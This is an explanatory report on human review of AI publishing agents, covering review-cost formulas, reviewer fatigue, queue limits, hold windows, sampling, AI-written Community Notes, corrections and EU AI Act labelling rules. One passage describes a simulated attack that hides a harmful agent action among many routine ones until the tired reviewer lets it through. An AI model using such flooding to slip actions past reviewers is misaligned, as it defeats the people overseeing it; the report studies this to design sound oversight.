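p × c × L > r

Suppose 2% of posts contain errors (p), the editor catches 50% of those (c), and each review costs $1 (r). The dollar might include 75 cents for 90 seconds of the editor's time and 25 cents for a six-minute delay. For every 100 posts, the railway spends $100 and the editor catches one of the two that contain errors, so review pays if the average error costs more than $100.

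The average cost of an error can be misleading. If 49 out of 50 errors cost $5 each and the fiftieth costs $10,000, the average is about $205 and review is worth its cost, even though most of the errors it catches are trivial. The rule works better when applied separately to each type of post. A wrong departure time for the last train, for example, might leave ten passengers each paying $60 for a taxi.

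A tired reviewer catches fewer errors, which raises the threshold. Anthropic's testers had catch rates of about 17% early in a session and 5% late. At those rates, an error would have to cost more than $294 early in a session, or $1,000 late, for review to be worth the money. The $600 error about the last train would therefore not justify a $1 review late in a session. Tired reviewers may also read faster, which reduces r. At 50 cents a post and a 5% catch rate, the threshold would be $500.

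The rule compares one kind of review with no review at all, so it doesn't imply that the railway should publish last-train times unchecked. Better options may be available, such as the database check on departure times or review by a rested colleague. An automated check can also select posts for the editor to review. If one in eight of those posts is wrong and the editor again catches half of the errors, reviewing them is worth the cost when the loss from an error is above $16.

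The rule omits the value lost when a reviewer blocks a good post. If an editor wrongly rejects 3% of good posts and each would have been worth $5, the loss adds about 15 cents to the cost of every review and raises the threshold from $100 to about $115.

Review is more expensive when the queue is busy. If six minutes of delay cost 25 cents, an hour costs $2.50, and the threshold at 39 drafts an hour is $325. Each post also delays those behind it, so at 30 drafts an hour, sending one more to the reviewer adds 24 minutes of waiting in total, six for that post and 18 for the others. At 36 drafts an hour, it adds two and a half hours.

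Bartolucci and Vivo derive a similar rule for a reviewer who can estimate the risk of each draft at a glance. The reviewer should check a draft only if its probability of containing an error exceeds:

π* = θ/(κK)

Here θ is the cost of reviewer time, including the delay to other work, κ measures how quickly checking reduces the risk, and K is the loss from an error that gets through. Congestion raises θ, so the reviewer skips more drafts and spends less time on the rest. In the paper's numerical example, risky drafts become more common and need longer checks, which lengthens the queue. The threshold then rises from about 11% to 33%, so the reviewer passes more doubtful drafts unread just when there are more of them. This mathematical result assumes an efficient reviewer and does not depend on tiredness. Real editors may behave differently, but rest breaks alone may not keep review thorough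 when the queue is long.

### Review at a company that doubled its output

The best evidence on what happens when AI output outgrows review capacity comes from programmers. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a mid-sized software company whose technology chief announced in June 2025 that engineers should double the number of pull requests (proposed code changes) they merged within twelve months. The company provided AI coding tools without spending limits. The researchers analysed 196,212 pull requests and followed 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

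By April 2026, merged pull requests per engineer had risen to 2.31 times their early 2025 level. To estimate how much of this was due to AI, the researchers compared how each developer's output changed after adopting the tools with how it changed for colleagues whose AI use stayed the same. Their main estimate is that AI use at its April 2026 level increased output by 46%.

The total number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold, but the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5-fold. Review changed as follows:

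| Share of pull requests | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| Human review with a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

Reviewers took on more work than the percentages suggest. For every 100 pull requests in the earlier period, there were 310 in the later one. People reviewed about 211 of these, up from 89, and commented on about 65, up from 39. The number without any human review rose from 11 to about 99. The number of pull requests with comments grew only slightly faster than the number of reviewers. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while the number approved without comment roughly doubled. This would be expected if each reviewer had time for only a few careful reviews, although a reviewer can also read carefully and approve without commenting.

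Review also became slower. Before the increase, the slowest tenth of pull requests with a commented human review took at least 63 hours from the first commit to the end of the process. This figure peaked at 114 hours and was still around 73 in 2026. Across all pull requests, the delay fell again in early 2026, mainly because more of them bypassed careful human review.

The researchers found no sudden drop in quality. Developers didn't reverse a larger share of their changes, and AI-written changes weren't followed by an unusual number of bug fixes. But these measures miss defects that nobody has noticed or repaired. They are less reassuring for a publisher, who can't take back an email once it is sent. The company was unusually favourable to AI, so other companies may see smaller gains in output.

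Public code shows a similar pattern among the heaviest users. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined open-source AI projects at 224 organisations. People reviewed roughly 80% of pull requests without signs of AI, but fewer than 30% of pull requests from developers who run fleets of agents. In early 2024, before such tools were in use, people reviewed only about 50% of these developers' pull requests, so agents can't explain the whole gap. The smaller gap between AI and other pull requests disappeared when the researchers weighted the results by contributor, which suggests that a few very productive accounts caused much of it.

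AI-written code may also need more review per item. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which AI-generated code went through 11.8% more rounds than human-written code. A study by He and colleagues found no such difference at their company. If the railway's posts took 11.8% longer to review, the editor could handle only about 36 an hour, and the mean time to clearance would rise from 6 minutes to about 10.

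### Anthropic's 25% figure

Anthropic reports that users at its Team and Enterprise customers who have adopted auto mode "ship about 25% more PRs" (pull requests). An increase is plausible, since these users have fewer prompts to answer, but the company describes no control group and doesn't say whether it compared them with other people or with their own earlier output.

If the 25% figure comes from comparing users of auto mode with other people, auto mode may have attracted developers who were already the most productive. At the company He and colleagues studied, early adopters of AI tools were producing far more than their colleagues before they adopted the tools, by nearly two standard deviations (a measure of how much individuals differ). If users of auto mode had always produced 25% more, the comparison would show the same difference even if auto mode had no effect.

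If Anthropic compared users' output with their own earlier output, better models or growing experience could explain any increase. Even with 28 months of records, He and colleagues estimated the average effect of adopting AI tools at anywhere from about 14% to 42%, depending on the statistical method. Anthropic could get a clearer answer by switching auto mode on for randomly chosen teams and comparing their output with other teams' output.

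The figure also doesn't show how the extra work affected reviewers. If the railway's agent wrote 25% more posts, the editor would receive 37.5 an hour instead of 30, and the average post would take 24 minutes to clear instead of 6.

### Review before publication on Wikipedia

Wikipedia provides evidence from actual publishing, although its contributors were mostly people. Several language editions use FlaggedRevs, software that holds edits from new and anonymous users until a trusted volunteer approves them. Until then, readers see the last approved version. On the German edition, a user becomes trusted automatically after at least 300 edits, including at least 30 with comments.

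In *The Risks, Benefits, and Consequences of Prepublication Moderation*, Tran, Champion and colleagues (2022) studied 17 editions for the 12 months before and the 12 months after each one turned the system on. They looked for a sudden jump or a change in trend at that point. Because the editions differ greatly in size, they expressed each change in standard deviations of that edition's own monthly figures.

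The number of publicly visible edits that editors later reversed fell sharply, by 1.78 standard deviations for anonymous users and 1.76 for newly registered ones. It did not clearly change for experienced users, most of whose edits went public without review. Part of the drop follows from the design, since a bad edit can't appear while it is waiting for review. But the drop also shows that reviewers rejected many bad edits.

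FlaggedRevs didn't measurably improve what people submitted. The share of edits that editors reversed stayed about the same, perhaps partly because the system doesn't tell contributors whether a reviewer has accepted their edit. Similarly, if a gate doesn't tell an agent why a post was rejected, a publisher can expect it to keep bad posts from readers but not to stop the agent from writing them.

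Effects on activity were mostly small or uncertain. Edits by anonymous users immediately fell by 0.63 standard deviations. The researchers write that this drop isn't significant after correcting for multiple tests, but their reported p-value of 0.003 is below their corrected threshold of 0.00625. There was no clear effect on newly registered users or on the total number of edits. Before the change, about 67% of registered newcomers whose first edit never went public returned for a second session within 60 days. That rate fell by about 2% afterwards.

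These results don't prove that delay is harmless. The study could reliably detect only immediate changes of about 0.4 standard deviations or more in monthly activity, so it may have missed smaller ones. It also averages across editions with very different waits. By the time of the study, an anonymous edit typically waited two hours on the German edition, which had 19,994 reviewers, and more than 13 days on the Russian one, which had 2,422. If only long waits drive people away, the average could hide the effect.

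### Why an agent can flood the queue

Many volunteers edit Wikipedia because they enjoy seeing their work appear and want other editors to recognise it. A long wait for review takes away some of that reward, and contributors may give up. Losing them harms the encyclopedia, but it also limits the review queue, because fewer new edits arrive when reviewers fall behind.

A publishing agent's scheduler starts the next run whether or not an editor has read the last post, and an operator can double the output by changing one setting. If the railway's agent wrote 60 posts an hour, 160 would be waiting for review at the end of the first day. By Friday evening there would be 800, which would take 20 hours to read, and most of Monday's service notices would be useless.

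Rejections can increase the reviewer's workload. If the editor rejects a quarter of submissions and the agent revises and resubmits each one until it is accepted, 30 new drafts an hour become 40 submissions, which is the reviewer's full capacity. A limit of one revision per draft would reduce this to 37.5. After a second rejection, the harness can store the draft until an editor asks for it.

An attacker can create such a flood on purpose. Turan also simulated an attack that hides a harmful action behind routine ones. When the software sent 88% of routine actions to the reviewer, the harmful action got through 40% of the time after 50 routine actions. When it sent 26%, the attack failed until there were about 100 routine actions. By about 250, the attack succeeded around 80% of the time in both cases. These results depend on Turan's assumption about how quickly people tire, but an agent that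 answers readers' comments would be an easy target because anyone can post 250 comments.

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends setting a maximum load for each reviewer and tracking how long items wait and how many the reviewer approves per hour. When the load is too high, the system should slow down, pause less important agents or bring in more reviewers. A sudden rise in approvals per hour may mean the reviewer has stopped reading the items.

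The simplest way to enforce this is to limit the number of unreviewed drafts. Suppose the harness stops the railway's agent from drafting whenever 20 posts are waiting or under review. The last of them will then clear review in about half an hour on average, however fast the agent writes. At 39 drafts an hour, the limit would cut the agent's output by about 4%. At 60 an hour it would cut output by about a third, but the editor couldn't have read those posts anyway. Cancellations should bypass the limit and go to the front of the queue, so that a backlog of travel tips can't block them. A railway that wants to publish more than its editors can read has to let some posts go out unread, for example by checking only a sample or using a hold window.

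## Publishing without reviewing every item first

An operator who lets some posts go out unread can give editors a limited time to object, have them read a random sample, show each post to a small audience first, or send editors only the posts that look risky.

### A hold window

A hold window delays a finished post for a fixed time, during which an editor may veto it. On the railway blog, it could work like this:

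1. The agent finishes a post. The software schedules it for 30 minutes later and notifies the editor.
2. The editor can veto the post, change it or release it early.
3. When the time runs out, the publishing service checks once more for a veto and then sends the post.

A 30-minute delay before publishing helps only if someone is watching the queue. An editor who checks it once an hour sees only the posts from the last 30 minutes, which is half of them. If the editor catches half of the errors in those, the delay stops about 1.2 of the day's 4.8 wrong posts. At night, when no one is watching, it stops none and the news goes out half an hour later.

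A hold window also hides an overload that a confirmation gate would reveal, because unread posts are published when the window ends instead of piling up in the queue. If the agent writes 60 posts an hour and the editor reads 40, 20 go out unread every hour, and the log shows "no veto" both for these and for the posts the editor read and allowed. The software should therefore record whether an editor opened each post.

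Running the clock only while an editor is logged in is safer, because posts finished at night then wait until morning. The railway can choose the length of the window from its own records. If the editor opens 95% of notifications within 20 minutes, a 30-minute window is reasonable. That wait suits travel tips but is too long for a platform change ten minutes before departure.

### A random sample

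The software randomly selects some of the finished posts, say one in ten, and sends them to an editor before publication. It publishes the others immediately. The agent must not be able to find out which posts the editor will read.

If a day's output contains b bad posts and each has a chance s of review, the chance that the editor sees none of them is:

(1 − s)ᵇ

If an agent publishes ten bad posts in a day and each has a 10% chance of review, the chance that the editor reviews none of them is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. The editor then has no reason to suspect a problem. If the editor also overlooks half of the errors in the reviewed posts, the chance of finding none rises to about 60%.

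Reviewing a random 10% of posts before publication stops only one bad post in ten on average, so it is more useful for measuring the error rate than for protecting readers. If an agent produces ten bad posts a day, the chance that reviewers see none of them in five days is 0.5%. Sampling will therefore usually reveal a persistent problem within a week, but dozens of bad posts will have gone out by then.

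Sampling catches clusters of errors more easily than isolated ones. If the agent misreads a timetable and writes 20 wrong posts from it, a 10% sample misses all of them only about 12% of the time. An editor who finds one can then look for others from the same source.

Problems in a small category are harder to find. Suppose the railway publishes 24 posts about refunds a day and a fifth of them are wrong. A 10% sample misses all the wrong posts on 62% of days. If the editor instead reads half of the refund posts, about ten more a day, that figure falls to 8%.

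### Are 30 to 50 good drafts enough?

In *Draft-and-Approve AI Agents*, Mercier (2026) recommends reviewing 30 to 50 real posts before letting an agent publish on its own. The article appeared on the blog of Twin, which sells such agents, but the advice is common and easy to test.

If the agent's true error rate is p, the chance of n posts in a row without an error is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which this chance falls to 5%, which is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n.

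| Reviewed posts, all correct | 95% upper bound on the error rate | Wrong posts a day at that rate, out of 240 |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 23 |
| 50 | 5.8% | 14 |
| 150 | 2.0% | 5 |
| 300 | 1.0% | 2 |

An agent that produces 50 good drafts in a trial with no errors could still have an error rate of about 6%. The true rate may be much lower, but 50 drafts are too few to show that. The 6% figure assumes that the editor catches every error. If the editor catches only half of them, the upper bound after 50 apparently correct posts is about 12%.

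Repeated trials weaken the evidence further. If the operator adjusts the prompt after each failed trial and tries again, an agent with a 2% error rate has a 74% chance of passing at least one of three 50-post trials, even if the adjustments don't lower the error rate.

An agent with a 20% error rate has only about a 0.1% chance of writing 30 correct posts in a row. Mercier also limits autopublishing to channels where the rules are stable and mistakes do little harm, and wants a way to undo posts. Under those conditions, 50 drafts may be enough for travel tips but are too few for last-train times. Separately, Mercier suggests measuring quality on one channel for two weeks. On the railway blog, that would be 2,400 posts in ten working days, enough to distinguish a 2% error rate from a 3% one.

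### A small audience first

A publisher can also let a few readers see a post before the rest. The railway might send its newsletter to 500 randomly chosen subscribers, wait two hours for complaints, and then send it to the other 9,500. An error reported in that time reaches only 5% of the list.

Sending to a first batch before the rest of the list works only if the first readers report errors. Suppose one in 500 recipients of a railway's email would notice a wrong departure time and report it. A first batch of 500 has a 63% chance of producing at least one report. For a 95% chance, the railway would need about 1,500 recipients, or 15% of its list. Many people also open email in the evening, so two hours without complaints may only mean that few have read it.

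Asking people to check works better than waiting for them to complain. The railway could send each issue to 20 station staff, ask "Is anything here wrong?" and wait for five replies before publishing it. Staff will probably spot a wrong platform, but may know as little about refund rules as passengers. If the first readers are customers, it is fairer to choose a new random group for each issue, because a fixed group would receive every error.

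### Risky topics and low confidence

The fourth method sends an editor only the posts most likely to do harm. Rules can select posts about fares, refunds, accidents or named people. These rules should use the text of the post rather than a label chosen by the agent, because a post labelled "travel tip" may recommend a restaurant near the station and also mention the last train home.

Selecting posts by the model's own confidence is riskier, and the operator first has to compare the stated figures with actual errors. In this invented example, an editor has checked 1,000 posts in full:

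| Stated confidence | Posts | Errors if the figure were accurate | Errors found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 700 | 7 | 11 |
| 95% | 200 | 10 | 5 |
| 80% | 100 | 20 | 4 |

Errors appear in 4% of the low-confidence posts and 1.6% of the highest-confidence posts. But if the editor reads only the 100 low-confidence posts, 16 of the 20 errors still get published. More than half of all the errors are in the highest-confidence group.

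Confidence figures can be accurate without helping an editor choose which posts to read. For example, if 2% of posts contain errors, a model that reports 98% confidence for every post is exactly right, but its figures don't distinguish the posts with errors from the rest. The useful test of a threshold is what share of the errors falls below it. Once the railway relies on a threshold, editors should keep sampling the high-confidence posts, or nobody will discover when the model starts reporting high confidence for posts with a new kind of error.

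### AI-written Community Notes

X's Community Notes comb ​ines a small first audience with a promotion scheme for AI writers. Volunteers propose short notes that add context to misleading posts, and other volunteers rate them. A note appears publicly only if raters who usually disagree find it helpful. Since 2 September 2025, AI systems can propose notes too, but people's ratings still decide which ones appear. Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026) describe the rules as of June 2026 in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*. They work on the project at SpaceXAI and run the largest AI writer, the Community Writer.

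A new AI writer on Community Notes must first pass checks on its last 50 notes. At least 95% must have working links, at least 98% must pass an abuse classifier, and enough must score well on a model that predicts helpfulness. After the writer passes, raters still judge each note before the public sees it. Even so, *AI Writers on Community Notes*, an outside evaluation by the R Street Institute, found that two AI accounts later received favorable verdicts only 32% and 46% of the time, compared with 68.5% for human writers.

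After admission, the number of notes a writer may submit depends on its hit rate:

hit rate = (notes rated helpful − notes rated not helpful) / all notes

The main calculation ignores undecided notes with fewer than ten ratings. A hit rate of 10% allows 50 notes a day, 15% allows 200, and 20% allows the maximum of 500. To prevent sudden jumps, the daily limit can't exceed five times the writer's recent daily average. Human writers' hit rate averages about 1.4%, which would limit an AI writer to five notes a day.

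Demotion is quicker than promotion. If raters reject three of the last five notes that received a verdict, the limit falls to five notes a day. If they reject eight of the last ten, it falls to two. Miller and colleagues call the second rule a "killswitch", though it acts automatically, like a circuit breaker. The published algorithm has no rule for a change of model, so a writer with a good record can switch models and keep its limit until the verdicts get worse.

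The limits also apply to each account separately. In June 2026, the Community Writer submitted notes on roughly 1,400 posts a day, which requires at least three accounts even if each one submits the maximum.

R Street Institute counted 93 AI notes in September 2025 and 8,109 in February 2026. Early in the rollout, eight AI accounts wrote 5% to 10% of the notes visible each day, according to an analysis reported by the Columbia Journalism Review. By the first three weeks of May 2026, eight AI contributors wrote 50.3% of them, according to Indicator, a publication that described the operators as hobbyists and researchers. In June, the Community Writer alone wrote 52%, according to its developers. If that is right, much of the AI output now comes from the organisation that runs the system. The total number of notes shown per day, by people and AI, rose by 86% between September 2025 and September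 2026.

Estimates of how often AI notes succeed vary. The R Street Institute examined all notes from September 2025 to March 2026. For *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (2026), Li and Bakker ran their own AI writer for three months and compared its notes with those people wrote about the same posts. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (De, Slaughter and colleagues, 2026) covered February to early May 2026.

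| Study | AI notes shown | Human notes shown |
|---|---|---|
| R Street Institute | 18.0% | 8.9% |
| Li and Bakker | 13.1% | 18.0% |
| De and colleagues | 14.1% | 9.0% |

The second row suggests that AI writers lead partly because of which posts they cover. They receive posts that users have already flagged, while people can write about anything, including posts that hardly anyone will see. On posts with both human and AI notes, the human notes appeared more often, but this comparison is also biased. Two thirds of the human notes came first, and human notes collected a median of 51 ratings, compared with 22 for the AI notes. When Li and Bakker counted only raters who had rated every note on a post, the AI notes scored slightly higher.

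AI notes don't get a verdict much faster than human notes. R Street Institute found a median of 6.0 hours from submission to verdict for AI notes and 6.3 for human notes, and a tenth of all verdicts took almost two days. However, on posts where the Community Writer and another writer both proposed a note, the Community Writer submitted first 60% of the time.

Most notes never receive a verdict. R Street Institute found that 71.5% of AI notes were still waiting for more ratings. A note stays hidden if too few people rate it, whereas a post in a hold window is published if nobody intervenes. The drawback is that good notes stay hidden too. Agents of Influence's *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* reports that being accurate and neutral does not guarantee that a note will be published. The bot's developer also still approves its notes before they go to the raters.

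Revisions can make the shortage of ratings worse. In X's Collaborative Notes, AI drafts a note and the system revises it after volunteers suggest changes. De and colleagues found that the revisions improved the notes, but only 1.8% of them reached the public. Only about 41% of the people who rated a first version returned for the second, so each revision needed many new raters. A publisher that releases posts in stages has the same problem whenever it changes a post after the first readers have approved it.

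Using AI to write Community Notes saves labour in writing but not in review. R Street Institute calculated that each AI note shown required 304 ratings, including ratings of notes that failed. At its assumed 1.5 minutes per rating, that is 7.6 hours of volunteers' time, whereas the railway's editor has 90 seconds for each post. Few companies could find enough willing readers to review their posts this way.

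The raters also judge whether a note is useful, which is separate from whether it is true. "Note not needed" was the most common reason for rating an AI note unhelpful, appearing in half of those ratings. A publishing agent may also produce unneeded posts, since it is set up to post even on days with little to announce.

### From drafts to limited autopublishing

The railway can borrow X's idea that an agent earns and loses permissions on its record, but it should keep a separate record for each channel and type of content:

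| Content | Most the agent may do | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Travel tips on the blog | Autopublish up to 20 a day, with a 10% sample | Errors are usually cheap, and an editor can fix the page |
| Timetable notices on the blog | Autopublish if the times match the database | Software can check the most harmful errors |
| Refunds and fares on the blog | Hold window while an editor is logged in | Errors cost passengers money |
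| Newsletter | Confirmation gate | Nobody can recall an email |
| Accidents and named people | Drafts only | A person should decide whether to publish anything |

All content starts as drafts. An editor reads every post and records serious errors, minor errors and posts that were correct but unnecessary. Before letting a type of post publish without review, the railway might require 300 in a row without a serious error, which puts the upper bound on the serious error rate at 1%. Refund posts, at 24 a day, could reach this in 13 working days. A weekly newsletter would need almost six years, so the railway should keep reviewing each issue before publication, which is little work at one issue a week.

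A promoted type then moves up gradually. It might spend two weeks in a hold window, then autopublish five posts a day, then 20. Editors keep reading a sample at every stage, because otherwise the agent's record would end on the day the type was promoted.

Demoting an agent requires less evidence than promoting it. After one serious error, the affected type of content goes back to drafts until someone has found the cause, and so do other types that use the same source. Minor errors can count towards a threshold that triggers demotion, as in a circuit breaker. Any editor may demote the agent, but only the person responsible for the channel may promote it again.

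A new model, a rewritten prompt or a new data source also sends the agent back to drafts, whatever its record. To shorten the interruption, the railway can have the new model write drafts alongside the old one for a few weeks before the switch. It should also lock the model version in its settings where the supplier allows this, because an automatic update could change the model without anyone starting a new trial. It helps to switch content types one at a time, because the editor will have six hours of reading again if they all return to drafts on the same day.

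### What corrections can repair

A system that publishes posts without review depends on correcting or retracting some of them afterwards. A correction replaces the wrong part of a post and tells readers what changed, while a retraction withdraws the whole post. Both protect people who arrive later, but they don't reach someone who has already read the error, left the page and acted on it.

Community Notes on X provide some evidence on how well an attached correction works. Miller and colleagues cite two outside studies. One found that reposts of a misleading post dropped by 46% after a note appeared. The other found that notes reduced the spread of such posts by 62% on average and roughly doubled the odds that users deleted them.

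A note prevents fewer reposts the later it appears. If 70% of a post's reposts happen before the note appears, a 46% cut in the remainder prevents only about 14% of the total. A verdict typically comes six hours after somebody writes the note, and by then much of the period in which a correction could help has passed.

Many false posts never receive a correction. On 19 October 2026, NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, examined 189 posts on X with false claims about the US midterm elections. Only 13 had a Community Note by the next day, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's X 'Failed' to Flag 93% of False US Midterm Claims* (2026). One post from March had more than 270,000 views and still no note. Election claims are hard to correct this way because a note needs agreement between people who normally disagree. The Straits Times' *X Community Notes ‘failed’ to flag US election falsehoods,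 study says* reports that researchers expect the system to work best on topics with broad consensus.

A publisher can correct its own post more easily because it doesn't need anyone's agreement. But a note on X stays attached to the post when people share it, whereas a newsletter correction is a second email. Suppose 4,000 of the railway's 10,000 subscribers read a wrong time for the last train. If half of them open the correction, 2,000 still have the wrong time, although putting the right time in the subject line would reach some of them. The correction also has to arrive before they leave for the train. After that, the railway can only compensate them, for example by paying for taxis.

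On the website, the correction belongs at the top of the original page, where people who follow an old link will see it. If the railway corrects the time without a note, earlier readers won't know that the time they saw was wrong. For a retraction, the railway should keep the page's address and replace the text with a short explanation, because readers who reach an error page won't learn that the information was false. It should also remove the old text from the material its agent reads, or the agent may later use its own mistake as a source.

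## Legal rules on human review and stopping

A publisher in the European Union can let its agent's posts go out without anyone reading them first, but it may then have to tell readers that AI wrote them. Article 50(4) of the EU's AI Act has imposed this duty since 2 August 2026. The Omnibus, a law that amended the Act in July 2026, didn't postpone it. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) gives extra time, until 2 December 2026, only to companies that supply generative AI systems, and only for the machine-readable marks those systems must add to their output. A publisher that only uses such a system is a "deployer" and gets no extra time.

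### Which posts need a label

Article 50(4) of the EU AI Act covers AI-generated or AI-manipulated text that a deployer publishes to inform the public on matters of public interest. The deployer must disclose that AI generated or manipulated the text, unless the text has gone through human review or editorial control and a person or company holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. The Article therefore doesn't require a confirmation gate, because a publisher can label its posts instead of reviewing them.

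The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) treat text as published if a fairly large and open-ended number of unrelated people can read it, even if they have to subscribe. The railway's newsletter seems to qualify. An email to one customer doesn't, and neither does a post on a company's internal network, such as the one in the Meta incident. They define matters of public interest to include politics, public services, health, consumer safety and anything else, even local, that merits public debate. The rule doesn't cover ordinary advertisements or product descriptions.

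The Commission gives a weather institute's AI-generated storm warning on social media as an example of text that needs a label. A railway notice that a storm has closed a line is very similar. A restaurant tip is probably exempt. A routine timetable change is harder to classify, because the public relies on the service but the change itself hardly merits debate.

Readers must be able to see the label when they first encounter the text, so a sentence in the terms of use isn't enough. Whether the rule applies depends on the publication date, so a post that the agent wrote in July 2026 needed a label if the scheduler released it in August.

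A publisher outside the EU also has to comply if it intends people in the EU to read its posts. A company that only hosts the blog isn't a deployer, and neither is someone who runs an agent for personal, non-professional purposes. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the lower amount applies, so one with a turnover of €2 million would risk at most €60,000.

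### Does one click count as review?

The Act doesn't define human review. The Commission defines it as a deliberate examination of a text's substance by someone with relevant knowledge and professional judgement, including at least a check of the facts. Editorial control means that a responsible editor actually has the authority to approve, change or reject the text on substantive grounds. Spell-checking, automated review and "cursory editorial approval" don't qualify, nor does having an editorial policy alone.

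A single click can record a proper review, but it can't replace one. Under the Commission's wording, the result depends on what the editor does before clicking:

| Before clicking "approve", the editor | Likely result |
|---|---|
| Reads the post and compares its times with the timetable | Counts as review |
| Corrects spelling and tone | Doesn't count, because nobody checked the substance |
| Selects 40 unopened posts at once | Doesn't count |
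| Skims a post that a second AI model has checked | Doesn't count, and closely matches one of the Commission's own negative examples |
| Reads the post but leaves the times to a database check | Unclear |

The last case is unclear because the Commission doesn't accept automated review as a substitute for human review but doesn't rule it out as an aid. An editor who compares the post with the timetable row shown next to it has a stronger claim to have reviewed the post than one who sees only a green tick.

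The guidelines set no minimum reading time. Ninety seconds may be enough for a four-line notice about a platform change, but probably not for an article on fare policy. The reviewer's knowledge matters too, so a temporary worker who doesn't know the refund rules may be unable to review a post about them, however long they spend on it. A publisher whose editors approve requests out of habit, as most of Anthropic's testers seem to have done, may wrongly believe it has an exemption.

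If a hold window ends before anyone opens the post, the lack of an objection can't count as review either, because no person has examined the post. If the railway's editor reads a 10% random sample, or 24 of the day's 240 posts, any of the other 216 that concern a matter of public interest need a label.

AI edits after approval also end the exemption. If an editor approves an article about a fare increase and the agent then shortens it for the newsletter, the Commission would treat the shorter text as AI-generated, so it needs its own review or a label. The same would probably apply to a new headline, and to a translation that nobody has reviewed.

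### Where the law is unsettled

The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. A court might accept a lighter review than the Commission does, because the requirement to check facts appears in the guidelines but not in Article 50(4). In one example, the Commission accepts an AI-generated public safety warning that an official has "approved" before its release, but it does not describe what the official has to check. It is also unclear when an AI edit made after approval counts as substantive.

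The Act exempts a text from labelling only if it has had human review or editorial control and someone holds editorial responsibility for it, and the guidelines confirm that both are required. The EU's code of practice words this differently. Companies can sign this voluntary code to help demonstrate compliance, and about 190 organisations had done so by the end of July 2026, according to the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-generated Content*. Its part for deployers, *Labelling deep fakes and AI-generated and manipulated published text* (2026), describes the text that needs a label as text without human review or editorial control *and* without anyone holding editorial responsibility. Read literally, a company could avoid the label by naming a responsible editor who never reads anything. However, the Act takes precedence, and the code itself states that following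 it isn't conclusive evidence of compliance.

A publisher can avoid most of these questions by making the label the default. The publishing service adds it to every post and removes it only if it finds a valid approval for that exact version. If the approval record is missing, the post goes out with a label it may not have needed, which does little harm.

### What an approval record should contain

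The code's first draft, from December 2025, required companies relying on the exemption to document each review. According to Creatives Unite's *The EU is drafting rules to identify AI-generated content*, they had to record the person with editorial responsibility, the review measures, the approval date and the final approved version. The law firm Cooley's *First Draft Code of Practice on Transparency and Watermarking Released* (2025) similarly describes logs that name the human reviewer.

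The final code dropped this requirement. Signatories still need a written policy that identifies who is responsible and describes the staff and procedures for review. They also have to publish contact details, but they don't have to document individual reviews. Media companies that already follow recognised editorial standards can rely on their existing procedures.

Individual records are still useful, because a policy proves only that a company planned to review its posts. If an authority asks about one particular post, the publisher needs evidence about that post. A good record contains:

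- **The version approved.** This means the full text, pictures, destination and settings, with the hash that the gate computed. A link to the live page isn't enough, because someone may change the page later.
- **The approver.** Each editor needs a personal login, since a shared "newsroom" account can't identify who read the post.
- **The time.** The software should log when the editor opened the post as well as when they approved it.
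- **Any changes.** The record should distinguish changes by the editor from changes by AI, and include everything that happened between approval and publication.

It also helps to save the sources the editor saw, such as the timetable row, because the timetable may have changed by the time someone asks. The publishing service has to write the record itself, because a field the agent fills in, such as WordPress.com's "user_confirmed", would be weak evidence that a person approved anything.

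Such records can also count against the publisher. If an editor opened and approved 40 posts in two minutes, an official could reasonably conclude that the approvals were cursory. But a long gap between opening and approving doesn't prove that the editor was reading. A note such as "changed 23:10 to 23:40 after checking the timetable" is much better evidence of a substantive review.

### Article 14 and high-risk systems

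The AI Act has stricter human oversight rules for high-risk systems. Article 14 requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, and disregard, override or reverse that output. They must also be able to halt the system in a safe state with a stop button or a similar procedure. For a publishing agent, a safe state would mean that no further content reaches readers, including posts already scheduled.

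Article 14 also requires that the people overseeing the system be able to remain aware of automation bias. An editor may know about the bias and still approve a wrong departure time, so this is a modest requirement. The Article doesn't set a minimum share of errors that reviewers must catch, or require companies to test reviewers with planted errors.

Article 14 doesn't apply to most publishing agents because they aren't high-risk systems. Whether a system is high-risk depends mainly on its purpose. The National Law Review lists employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure among the fields covered by Annex III of the Act. Other high-risk systems are part of regulated products, such as medical devices. A railway may run critical infrastructure, but an agent that only writes its blog plays no part in running it. The Omnibus also clarifies that a system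 intended only for purposes such as user assistance or convenience isn't a safety component.

Annex III does, however, include systems intended to place targeted job advertisements and systems intended to influence elections or how people vote. An agent that publishes political messages meant to win votes could therefore be high-risk. So could an agent that decides which people see a vacancy, though one that only posts the vacancy on the company's website probably isn't.

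The Omnibus postponed the high-risk rules, including Article 14, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for systems in the Annex III fields. For systems covered through product law under Annex I, the rules apply from 2 August 2028. A system on the market before the relevant date generally has to comply only if its design changes significantly afterwards, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. These changes do not delay the labelling duty under Article 50(4).

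### Moffatt v. Air Canada

Compliance with the AI Act doesn't protect a publisher from claims by people who relied on a wrong post. The best-known case is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), decided by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims.

In November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for people travelling after a death in the family. The chatbot replied that a passenger could buy a normal ticket and apply for the reduction within 90 days. It also linked to a page with the airline's actual rule that passengers couldn't apply after travelling. Moffatt bought the tickets and applied, but didn't get the reduction.

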